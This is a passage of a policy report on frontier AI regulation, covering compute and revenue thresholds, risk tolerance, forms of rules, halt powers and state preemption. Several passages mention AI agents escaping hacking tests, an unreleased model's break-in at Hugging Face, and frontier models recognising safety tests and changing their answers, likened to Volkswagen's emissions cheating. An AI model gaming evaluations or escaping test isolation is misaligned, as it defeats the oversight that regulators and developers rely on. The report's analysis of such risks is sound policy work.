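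The secrecy is tolerable while the system remains voluntary, because a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. It would be a serious defect in a binding rule, because a court would hesitate to punish a company for crossing a threshold it had no way of knowing. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points to export controls, for which the government has published thresholds for decades, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, the government could likewise publish the abilities that trigger a review and keep the test questions secret.

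### Measuring the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying frontier AI rules to companies with certain characteristics, such as very high spending on AI research and development, instead of to certain models. A company's security, internal use of models and way of making decisions affect all of its models. A company also can't escape such a rule by splitting a training run or finding a cheaper way to train. Brundage and colleagues, including Ball and Ramakrishnan, likewise want auditors to examine the whole company, partly because a model can do harm before anyone outside has used it.

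Most proposals combine a compute threshold with a test of the company's revenue or spending. In California, according to JD Supra, a company that trains a model above 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", and one that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" with additional duties. A July summary of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) puts a company in the "large" tier if it has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. For the "very large" tier, the revenue figure is $5 billion and the spending figure is $10 billion. Trahan has since published a revised outline, so the tiers may change. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models above 10^25 operations and either have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or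 spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Small differences in wording determine which companies a law covers. The table applies four designs to four invented companies, all of which offer their models in Europe and California. "Spending" means yearly spending on AI development.

| Company | EU | California | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
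| Giant: 2 × 10^26 operations, $20 billion revenue, $15 billion spending | Full duties | Large | Very large | Covered |
| Rich start-up: 2 × 10^26 operations, $10 million revenue, $2 billion spending | Full duties | Lower tier | Lower tier | Covered |
| Mid-sized company: 3.6 × 10^25 operations, $600 million AI revenue, $400 million spending | Full duties | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Small firm with a distilled model: 3.6 × 10^23 operations, $10 million revenue, $5 million spending | Basic duties | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

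The rich start-up could be as dangerous as the giant, since it trains on the same scale. It stays out of the upper tiers in California and under the FRONTIER Act because both require revenue, which reflects how much customers pay for a model but very little about what the model can do. Anthropic's proposal covers the start-up because high spending alone is enough. Spending is a better guide to capability, though it is easier to dispute. The bill text published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) counts money for developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, regardless of how the company treats it in its accounts. That prevents some accounting tricks, but it also means a company that spends $990 million on development could cross the $1 billion line by spending another $20 million on security.

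None of the three American designs places duties on a small firm, even if its model could break into a hospital network. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed California's earlier safety bill in 2024. That bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million in compute, and he warned that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. The law he signed a year later also places no duties on small firms with such models.

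Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal would cover more companies. Any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework does not define "AI company", so a supermarket that trains a model to predict demand for milk might need a charter.

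### Counting users

Some laws base their requirements on how many people use a product. The EU's Digital Services Act gives online platforms and search engines extra duties once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. California's AI Transparency Act, which covers labelling of AI-generated content, applies to systems with more than a million monthly users. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission weighs the number of users, among other criteria, when it decides whether a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 operations needs the full set of duties. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it.

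Regulating AI by its number of users makes sense for harms that grow with the audience, such as misleading medical advice. If a chatbot gives one user in 100,000 advice that puts them in hospital, it harms ten people when it has a million users and 450 when it has 45 million. The number of users is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because one competent criminal may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The model behind the July break-in had no customers. Also, no one can reliably count the users of an open-weight model once people run it on their own machines.

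### A cheap screen followed by tests

A law can use compute to choose which models to test, then use the test results to choose which of them get heavier duties. To take invented numbers, suppose developers produce 1,000 models in a year, five of which are dangerous. A thorough test costs $1 million and detects a dangerous model 90% of the time.

| Which models get tested | Number tested | Dangerous ones among them | Cost of testing | Dangerous ones found, on average |
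|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those above a high compute line | 20 | 3 | $20 million | 2.7 |
| Those above a low compute line | 100 | 4 | $100 million | 3.6 |
| All | 1,000 | 5 | $1,000 million | 4.5 |

Lowering the threshold finds 0.9 additional dangerous models for $80 million. Testing every model finds another 0.9, but for an extra $900 million. With these numbers, a fairly low threshold is probably the best compromise. If a harmless model falls above the threshold, it gets one unnecessary test, but nobody tests a dangerous model that falls below it.

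The right threshold therefore depends on what the law requires of a company that crosses it. If it requires only a test, 10^25 is easier to defend than 10^26. If it imposes every duty at once, a higher threshold or an exemption for small companies makes more sense.

In an October dispute over Anthropic's draft bill, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, objected that a compute threshold of 10^25 would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is right that 10^25 will become an ordinary amount of compute. But Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework behind the bill also requires high revenue or high research spending. If the bill keeps that condition, a start-up below both figures would be exempt however much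 compute it used. Sacks's objection would be much stronger against a law that used only the compute threshold.

The EU's system is already close to a combined design. The AI Act's underlying criterion is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model above the 10^25 compute threshold meets this criterion, though the developer can try to rebut that presumption. CSIS notes that the European AI Office can also designate a model below the threshold. So the small firm in the earlier table could face the full duties if officials learned what its model could do, but a compute screen wouldn't help them find out.

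### Who can move the line

Any law that uses a numerical threshold needs someone with the power to change the number. The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either of them can extend that period.

California left the decision with its legislature. The statute, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer." If legislators acted on the first recommendation within the year, the new definition might take effect in January 2028. With sixfold yearly gains in efficiency, an ability that took 10^26 operations at the time of the recommendation would by then take about 1.7 × 10^25. An earlier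 draft of the law would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, but covering those developers would still have taken a new law. CSIS describes this process as slower than the European one but more democratic.

The June order allows even faster changes, because the NSA director can move the threshold without publishing the new one or giving reasons. But the director works for the president, and could move the threshold to cover a company the president disliked or to spare one he favoured. The government has already used other broad powers against one developer. De Mooy reports that a separate export-control order in June shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days.

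A statute could remove discretion by setting a schedule for the threshold, such as lowering it by a fixed factor every year. But estimates of how fast training is becoming more efficient range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so the schedule could be badly wrong within two years. If the cuts were too steep, the law would cover more and more harmless models.

Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with input from industry, academics and civil society, and with procedural and judicial safeguards against overly broad discretion. One way to do this would be to let the agency bring a dangerous model under the rules immediately, provided that it publishes its reasons, the developer can appeal to a court, and the decision lapses after a year unless the legislature confirms it. The agency could then respond to a small firm's dangerous model within days.

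## What has to be decided when a rule is written

Once a law covers a model, somebody still has to decide how much risk is tolerable, what the developer must do, what counts as proof that it has complied, and who may order a halt. Different people can make each of these four decisions, so developers might be a good choice for one and a bad choice for another.

Civil aviation shows how the four fit together. Regulators in Europe and the United States require that a catastrophic failure in an aircraft's systems, such as the loss of all its flight controls, be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers must also design the aircraft so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, which is a rule about conduct. They submit analyses and test results as proof. The regulator can ground an aircraft, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing's 737 MAX in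 March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people.

### Which decisions need experts

How much risk is tolerable is mainly a value judgement. An engineer can estimate how many crashes another backup system would prevent and how much it would add to the price of a ticket, but can't show whether the extra safety is worth the money. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), put the limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. A death is just as bad in either group, so the tenfold difference reflects a moral view that people who are paid to take a risk can reasonably bear more of it than people who never agreed to it.

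Required conduct and proof look much more technical. Suppose everyone agrees that agents in a hacking test should almost never escape. A security engineer knows more than a voter about how agents escape, and so about whether cutting the test computers off from the internet is enough. It takes statistics to judge whether 20 attempts to get round a filter are enough to show that it works.

But the choice of test also determines how much risk gets through. Suppose a legislature decides that a filter on weapons-related requests may let through at most 5% of attempts by experts. An evaluator makes a fixed number of attempts, and the filter passes if it blocks them all. The table shows how often filters of different quality would pass.

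| Attempts that really get through | Passes a test of 20 | Passes a test of 60 | Passes a test of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 5% |
| 5% (the legal limit) | 36% | 5% | almost never |
| 10% | 12% | 0.2% | almost never |

With 20 attempts, a filter that leaks twice as much as the law allows still passes about one time in eight. With 300 attempts, that filter almost never passes, but one that leaks a fifth as much as the law allows fails 95% of the time. Statistics can't settle whether releasing a bad filter is worse than holding back a good one. A technician who picks the number of attempts is therefore partly deciding how much risk is tolerable, perhaps without noticing.

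Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX similarly assumed that pilots would respond to a fault in a new flight-control system within about four seconds. A House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator. The official target for catastrophic failures had not changed, but because of this assumption, regulators approved an aircraft that did not meet it.

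So the division between values and technique is useful, although some choices about testing involve both. Experts should design the tests, but whoever sets the tolerable risk should also decide how often a test may pass a dangerous model and how often it may fail a safe one.

### Putting a number on tolerable risk

Aviation's number came partly from experience. According to guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators decided that new designs should have no more than one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided by 100 to get a limit of one per billion flight hours for each.

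Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered a similar approach to AI in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold sets how much risk is too much. For example, the rule might be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold lists abilities instead. Developers can test for these much more easily than they can estimate a risk, but the list doesn't show why those abilities are the ones that matter.

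Koessler and her colleagues therefore recommend that companies first set risk thresholds, then use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model. They also want regulators to explore risk thresholds, because they think regulators have the most legitimate claim to decide how much risk is too much.

Suppose a government tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that somebody uses a model to cause an epidemic. If 100 people a year would try, each can have at most about a 1 in a million chance of success, and evaluators can look for abilities that would push the chance above that. But nobody knows how many people would try. The limit for each person would be 1 in 100,000 if 10 people tried and 1 in 10 million if 1,000 did, so it could vary a hundredfold before anyone has tested the model.

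No developer can yet show that a frontier model meets a number like this. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a disaster happens less than once in a billion hours, a developer would need about 3 billion test hours without one. A million copies of a model running at the same time could complete these in about four months. The main obstacle is that the test hours have to resemble real use. Criminals will look for whatever the testers missed, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The copies also share the same flaws, so testing a million of them gives much weaker evidence than testing a million separately designed systems would.

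Aircraft manufacturers calculate the probability of a failure from the known failure rates of parts, not from test flights. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A language model has no parts with known failure rates. Neither does ordinary software, which is the part of an aircraft most like an AI model. For software, aviation regulators require a disciplined development process instead of a failure probability, and the process gets stricter as the possible consequences of a fault get worse.

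Congress might not set a numerical limit on risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, defines a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $100 billion a year and carried a 1% yearly chance of a $5,000 billion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion a year, so the model would pass. Aviation regulators, by contrast, don't accept a higher crash risk for a more profitable aircraft. The bill's definition also leaves out who gets the benefits and who suffers the loss.

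Under the bill, private organisations with a federal licence would apply this definition. Each would propose its own methods in its licence application, and an official at the Commerce Department would have to find them adequate. Specialists at a private organisation might then decide one of the least technical questions in the bill, whether a model's benefits to its customers justify a risk to everyone else.

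### What a poll can settle

If how much risk to tolerate is a value judgement, the public has a better claim to make it than any expert, and polls are one way to learn what people want. The Los Angeles Times reported a poll in which most Americans said AI was developing too fast. In the Verasight survey, a large majority wanted mandatory independent review. Crowell & Moring cite a November exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

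These results are good evidence that many people are unhappy with the present arrangements, and weaken the claim that only a few worried specialists want rules. They are much less useful for deciding how much risk to allow. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may fear a pandemic or losing a job, and the two fears call for different laws. The exit poll put AI and data centers in one question, so it counted a voter angry about electricity bills the same as one worried about hacking. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures restricting data centers, which suggests that electricity bills strongly influenced the poll result.

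Most people have little experience with probabilities as small as 1 in 10,000. If a pollster asked whether they would accept that yearly chance of a catastrophe in return for faster medical research, their answers would probably depend on the wording. A poll also can't show whether a filter works or how many attempts a test needs. Legislators can reasonably conclude from the polls that the public wants less risk than developers now choose for it, but they will have to decide how much less and answer to voters for that decision.

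### Five ways to write the same rule

After the break-in at Hugging Face, a legislature might want to stop agents in a hacking test from attacking anyone outside the test. It could write this aim into law in at least five forms, each of which relies on a different party to be competent.

| Form | The rule | Who has to know what |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Run hacking tests only on computers with no route to the internet. | The regulator must know which precaution works. |
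| Performance-based | Agents may reach outside systems in no more than one test run in a million. | The regulator must know how to measure escapes, and the developer how to prevent them. |
| Management-based | Before each test, work out how agents could escape, write a plan to stop them and follow it. | The developer must know its own systems, and the regulator must be able to recognise a bad plan. |
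| Disclosure | Publish how you isolate your tests, and report every escape within 72 hours. | Customers, researchers and journalists must understand what they read. |
| Licensing | Run no hacking tests until an agency has approved your test system. | The agency must know enough to decide in advance. |

The prescriptive rule is the easiest to enforce, since an inspector can look for a network connection. But it would also stop a developer from testing whether a model can attack a system over the internet, which a defender might need to know. The performance-based rule lets the developer choose its method, but a regulator would have to notice escapes that the developer might miss, as OpenAI's leaders did in early July.

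Companies can also satisfy a performance test without achieving the result it is meant to measure. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model that recognises tests could cause the same problem even if its developer acts in good faith.

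In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer explain when management-based rules make sense. They sort rules by whether the government steps in when a company plans its work, carries it out or produces results. Officials should regulate results if they can measure them easily, and they can prescribe a precaution if companies are so alike that it suits them all. Management-based rules, which govern planning, are most useful when results are hard to measure and companies differ. In food safety, one of the paper's examples, a bakery and a fish plant have different hazards, and an inspector can't test every fish, so the law makes each company find and control the points where its food could become contaminated.

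Frontier AI fits half of this description very well, because nobody can measure how well a company prevents catastrophes by counting them. It fits the other half less well, because the developers are few and fairly similar, which seems to favour prescription. But their methods change so quickly that a precaution suited to this year's models may be useless for next year's, and a rule about planning works as well when methods differ over time as when they differ between companies.

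The weakness of this form is that the company writes the plan. Coglianese and Lazer recognise that a company's interests may differ from the public's, in which case it may plan badly or fail to follow its plan. A 1989 Massachusetts law required factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to carry out the plans. Planning can still help, because some companies discover that the safer method is also cheaper. Lori Bennear (2007) found that factories in states with such laws reduced their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere. But preventing an AI catastrophe may be expensive, and the imaginary company that skipped a worthwhile precaution because it had too little to lose could also leave it out of its plan.

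Lawmakers must also choose how specific to be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and three colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as a requirement that AI systems be safe and secure, with detailed rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Detailed rules are easier to obey and enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and his colleagues would begin with principles and probably make the rules more specific as regulators learn. For this to work, they say, regulators would have to supervise closely how developers apply the principles, and governments would have to build up expertise urgently. Otherwise, developers would decide for themselves what the principles require.

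Licensing demands the most from a government because officials have to decide before anything has gone wrong. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something close to it in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, their bill would require developers of the largest models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, and to hand over code, training data and weights if asked. A licensing law still needs a standard for granting the licence, and that standard has to take one of the other forms.

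### Who makes the four decisions now

Most of the actual laws and bills combine several forms. The table shows who would make each decision under the main ones.

| Law or bill | Tolerable risk | Required conduct | Proof | Halt | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer, subject to the Commission | The Act, with detail from a voluntary code | Developer's evaluations, which the Commission can check | Commission | In force |
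| California S.B. 53 | Developer | Developer's framework, on topics the law lists | Developer's published reports | Nobody | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | Developer's framework, on topics the law lists | Developer's published reports | Nobody | Takes effect in January |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Developer | Developer's framework | Required outside auditor | Nobody | Approved |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Congress states the test, licensed verifiers apply it | Commerce Department sets minimums, developer writes the framework | Outside auditors, plus verifiers for the largest developers | Secretary of Commerce | Introduced |
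| FRONTIER Act, November revision | No change reported | Adds duties on AI that improves itself | Adds audits of the same | No change reported | Summary only |
| SAFE AI Act | Not in the sponsors' announcement | Federal requirements for frameworks | Outside reviewers | Federal emergency power | Outline only |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA), in effect | Commerce Department, with other agencies | NSA review | NSA, before release | Introduced |

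In the three states, developers make most of the decisions. Each legislature lists what a safety framework must cover, and the developer writes the framework. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but no official there approves the framework or can use S.B. 53 to stop a release. CSIS finds that lawmakers in California and New York at some stage added a requirement to use outside evaluators and then removed it. Both final laws require developers only to disclose whether they used one.

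The European Commission has much more power. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate serious risks to the public. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice set their own criteria for acceptable risk and promise not to go ahead with a model that doesn't meet them. But the Commission can demand further precautions, restrict a model, or have the developer withdraw it from the market. The Commission gained these powers in August 2026 under the Act's timetable, so there is little experience yet of how it uses them.

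None of the federal proposals is law. The FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act were before House committees in the autumn, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have not yet published a bill. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), they promise safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and a "targeted" power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Senator Mark Warner has also used the name SAFE AI Act for a separate proposal about testing by NIST.

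*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a September Reuters report that Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The negotiators had not yet published a text. The bill's future is uncertain. Thune and Cruz will lose their posts as majority leader and committee chair in January, although a bill on catastrophic risk would still need Republican votes.

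### Who may order a halt

An official who can stop a model quickly may prevent a disaster, but could also use the power against a company the president dislikes. The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with both possibilities. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

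The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would matter to Anthropic, whose models the government shut down in June through export controls. Anthropic's draft bill goes further. It would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to order the halt, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A judge is harder for a president to pressure, but is also slower and may know nothing about AI.

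The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would have the government review a model before its release. As MeriTalk describes the bill, the NSA would have 30 days for the review, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could deploy it.

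That last provision determines what happens when officials don't know whether a model is safe. An understaffed NSA would lead to unreviewed releases under the Gottheimer bill, while a slow Department of Energy could keep a harmless model off the market under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. A legislature that expects officials to be overworked should consider which mistake would be worse. For most models it is probably the delay, but it could easily be the unreviewed release if a model has already shown it can attack well-defended networks. The review would also come too late to prevent an incident like the one in July, which involved an unreleased model.

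### Whether any law requires enough safety

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks of frontier AI. ARI points out that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years, with no outside standard to stop it.

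The claim is right about California and New York. For example, a developer could publish a framework that lets it release a model whose filter stops only half of experts' attempts to get help with a biological weapon. It would comply with the law if it followed the framework and described the results honestly. Illinois' outside audit would change this only if the auditor is allowed to judge the framework itself as well as whether the company follows it.

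The gap in state law exists because stricter proposals failed. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the final version dropped this ban. California's 2024 bill, which was vetoed, had a similar one.

ARI's claim isn't true of every law. The EU's AI Act requires developers to mitigate serious risks and to protect their most capable models with an "adequate level" of cybersecurity. It doesn't define how much mitigation is enough, but the European Commission can order more and fine a developer that refuses. The Act has little bearing on ARI's argument about what Congress should do, beyond showing that a legislature can pass a law imposing such a duty.

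The FRONTIER Act is the hardest case. It has a standard of adequacy, the balance of benefits and catastrophic risk, and provides for somebody to apply it. Yet the penalties in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives don't quite cover a developer that falls short of that standard. If a licensed verifier finds the same weak filter at one of the largest companies, it reports this to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time and recommends a fix. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that is adequate, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the original report.

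The company can be fined up to $1 million a day for skipping any of these steps, but the section on verification sets no fine for completing them all and leaving the filter unchanged. The Commerce Department would write further regulations, including on when corrective action is mandatory, and these might close the gap. But the list of violations that carry a fine refers to sections of the bill itself, so a company could argue that it can't be fined for breaking such a regulation.

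The remaining remedy is an emergency order. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, and disobeying an order can cost $10 million a day. How much this helps depends on what "imminent" means. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Read literally, these definitions cover a present risk of a disaster that may be years away. A court might accept this reading or decide that Congress must have meant something more urgent.

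ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* credits the bill with outside assurance, mandatory frameworks and enforcement powers, but criticizes its preemption and its lack of a whistleblower channel. Congress could close the remaining gap by making it a violation to keep running a model for more than, say, 60 days after a verifier has found its safeguards inadequate. This would give private verifiers great power over developers, who would need a quick way to appeal.

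The American AI Security Act comes closest among the House bills to requiring adequate safeguards. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, so the NSA would in effect decide what was adequate. Its review would cover serious cyber threats and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The Senate negotiators' duty of care might require as much if it is worded to make developers take the precautions that would prevent a catastrophe, rather than only aim to prevent one.

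### A floor or a ceiling for the states

A federal law can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which doesn't. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would set a ceiling by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Its sponsors named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people who use or deploy AI, their protections for children and their control over what they buy. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive reports and sue developers under the federal law.

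On November 19 Trahan released a revised summary that changes the bill's standards from a maximum for state laws to a minimum. Broadband Breakfast reports that state laws more protective than the bill would remain in force. The SAFE AI sponsors also want a minimum that states can exceed.

The best argument for a ceiling is that a frontier developer makes one model for the whole country. Training a separate one for California would be impractical, so the strictest state's rule tends to apply everywhere, even though a voter in Texas can't vote for California's legislators. Catastrophic risks also cross state borders. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, opposes broad preemption but thinks the federal government should handle these risks, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

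The industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker for frontier safety than for online safety. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the same panel that some state online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the information they need to do so. A company can't easily meet both requirements. The frontier laws mostly differ in strictness. California gives a developer 15 days to report most serious incidents and New York gives it 72 hours, so a developer that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. The extra paperwork is a burden, but under these laws it falls on a handful of very rich companies.

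CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. It covers state AI laws in general (legislatures passed 131 in 2025), so it is very little help in judging what the country would gain from displacing three laws on catastrophic risk.

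The best argument for a floor is that Congress is slow and may get the rules wrong. If a federal ceiling misses a danger, no state can respond until Congress acts again. The June draft of the Obernolte–Trahan bill would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, and Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the states' floor into a federal ceiling (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but thought the harm from its preemption outweighed the good in the rest.

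Whether a federal ceiling on state AI rules is good depends on the federal rules that come with it. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reported that in March the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws while opposing any new federal body to regulate AI broadly. That would remove state rules and put little in their place. ARI would accept narrow preemption under a federal law that met its conditions, including mandatory standards and a power to stop dangerous models. Supporters of one strong national law and people who want to protect the states could therefore agree on a bill if the federal standard was good enough and an agency could update it quickly.

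If federal law sets a floor, somebody has to decide which state laws are more protective, as Broadband Breakfast points out. Suppose a state requires developers to report incidents within 24 hours but doesn't require audits, while the federal law allows 72 hours and requires audits. If a court compares the laws as a whole, it might strike down the state law, including the 24-hour deadline. If it compares them clause by clause, the developer has to report within 24 hours and have an audit. Comparing clause by clause is the more sensible way to read a floor, and Congress could write it into the bill to prevent years of lawsuits.

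The change may also lose votes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's revision and that she might go ahead without him. Democrats can pass it in the House alone. In the Senate they would usually need some Republican support, and a ceiling is one of the few things they could offer in exchange.

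## Do governments know enough to write the rules?

The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model and tell its developer what to fix, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce halt one. Both bills rely on officials being able to judge a frontier model, or at least to learn enough in time. If they can't, they may stop a harmless model or approve a dangerous one without noticing the mistake.

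Officials need four kinds of knowledge to write and apply such rules, and no organisation has all of them. The table uses a rule about isolating hacking tests as an example.

| Knowledge | What officials would have to find out | Who knows most |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about a particular model | Have its agents ever got out of a test? | The developer |
| Skill in building and testing models | Would a proposed barrier stop them? | Developers' engineers, and some specialists in universities, testing firms and government |
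| Threats | Who else would use these skills, and against what? | Intelligence agencies, and developers for misuse of their own products |
| Law and public priorities | Who already has the power to act, and how much delay would people accept for more safety? | Legislators, government lawyers and civil servants |

Governments know more than developers about threats and law. Much of what they know about threats is classified, so a developer may not know that a hostile state is looking for a certain kind of flaw, and the officials who do know may not be allowed to tell the developer.

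Governments are weaker on facts and skill, and the two gaps need different remedies. A legislature can cheaply give an agency the power to demand facts, but this won't help if nobody at the agency understands them. Skill is expensive because the agency has to compete with developers for staff.

### Discussing AI and building it

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. Collins had spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists without doing any physics. When he and a physicist answered the same written questions, most of the physicists who judged the answers couldn't tell which were his.

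Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies the distinction to AI and argues that oversight today relies on interactional expertise, meaning that officials can hold a credible conversation with developers but don't build models. This can be enough when the only obstacle is a company's secrecy. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its method is a trade secret, but a reviewer with statistical training could assess it if the company had to disclose it.

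Interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field competently without practising it, is much less useful if a system behaves differently when it is inspected. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised safety tests with close to 80% accuracy and adjusted their answers. An official with access to such a model's weights and full training records might still not know what it would do outside the test.

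That is a serious limit, but it also applies to developers. The engineers who trained a model can't reliably predict its behaviour from the weights either, so this is no reason to let them write the rules. Some officials can also do technical work as well as discuss it. The AI Security Institute built its own simulated company network and tested Mythos Preview on it, which takes contributory expertise in testing, if not in training frontier models.

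People with interactional expertise are also useful as translators. Rost describes how European standards bodies turn phrases in the AI Act such as "human oversight" into technical specifications, and how engineers' judgement can then replace the political debate behind the law. Someone who understands both the engineering and the politics is more likely to notice when that happens.

An agency can regulate a product well without being able to make it. Rost rated six systems of oversight on questions such as whether an independent body can hold the developer to account and whether anyone can stop the technology. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did best, and frontier developers' voluntary commitments did worst. By early 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. The ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost accepts that six cases can't show whether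 the FDA does well because it is mature and well designed or because the devices it reviews are much simpler than frontier models. The FDA had not authorised any device that used generative AI.

Some decisions require less understanding than others. An official can order a company to switch off a model without knowing how it works, but needs to know much more to judge whether the order is a good idea.

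### Models used only inside a company

Officials can learn about a product on sale even if its maker doesn't cooperate, because customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Officials have none of these sources when a developer uses a model only internally.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a circular problem with regulating internal models. A regulator normally establishes that a law applies to a company before demanding documents from it. With an internal model, the regulator needs those documents to find the facts that would show the law applies, such as how much compute the developer used and what the model can do.

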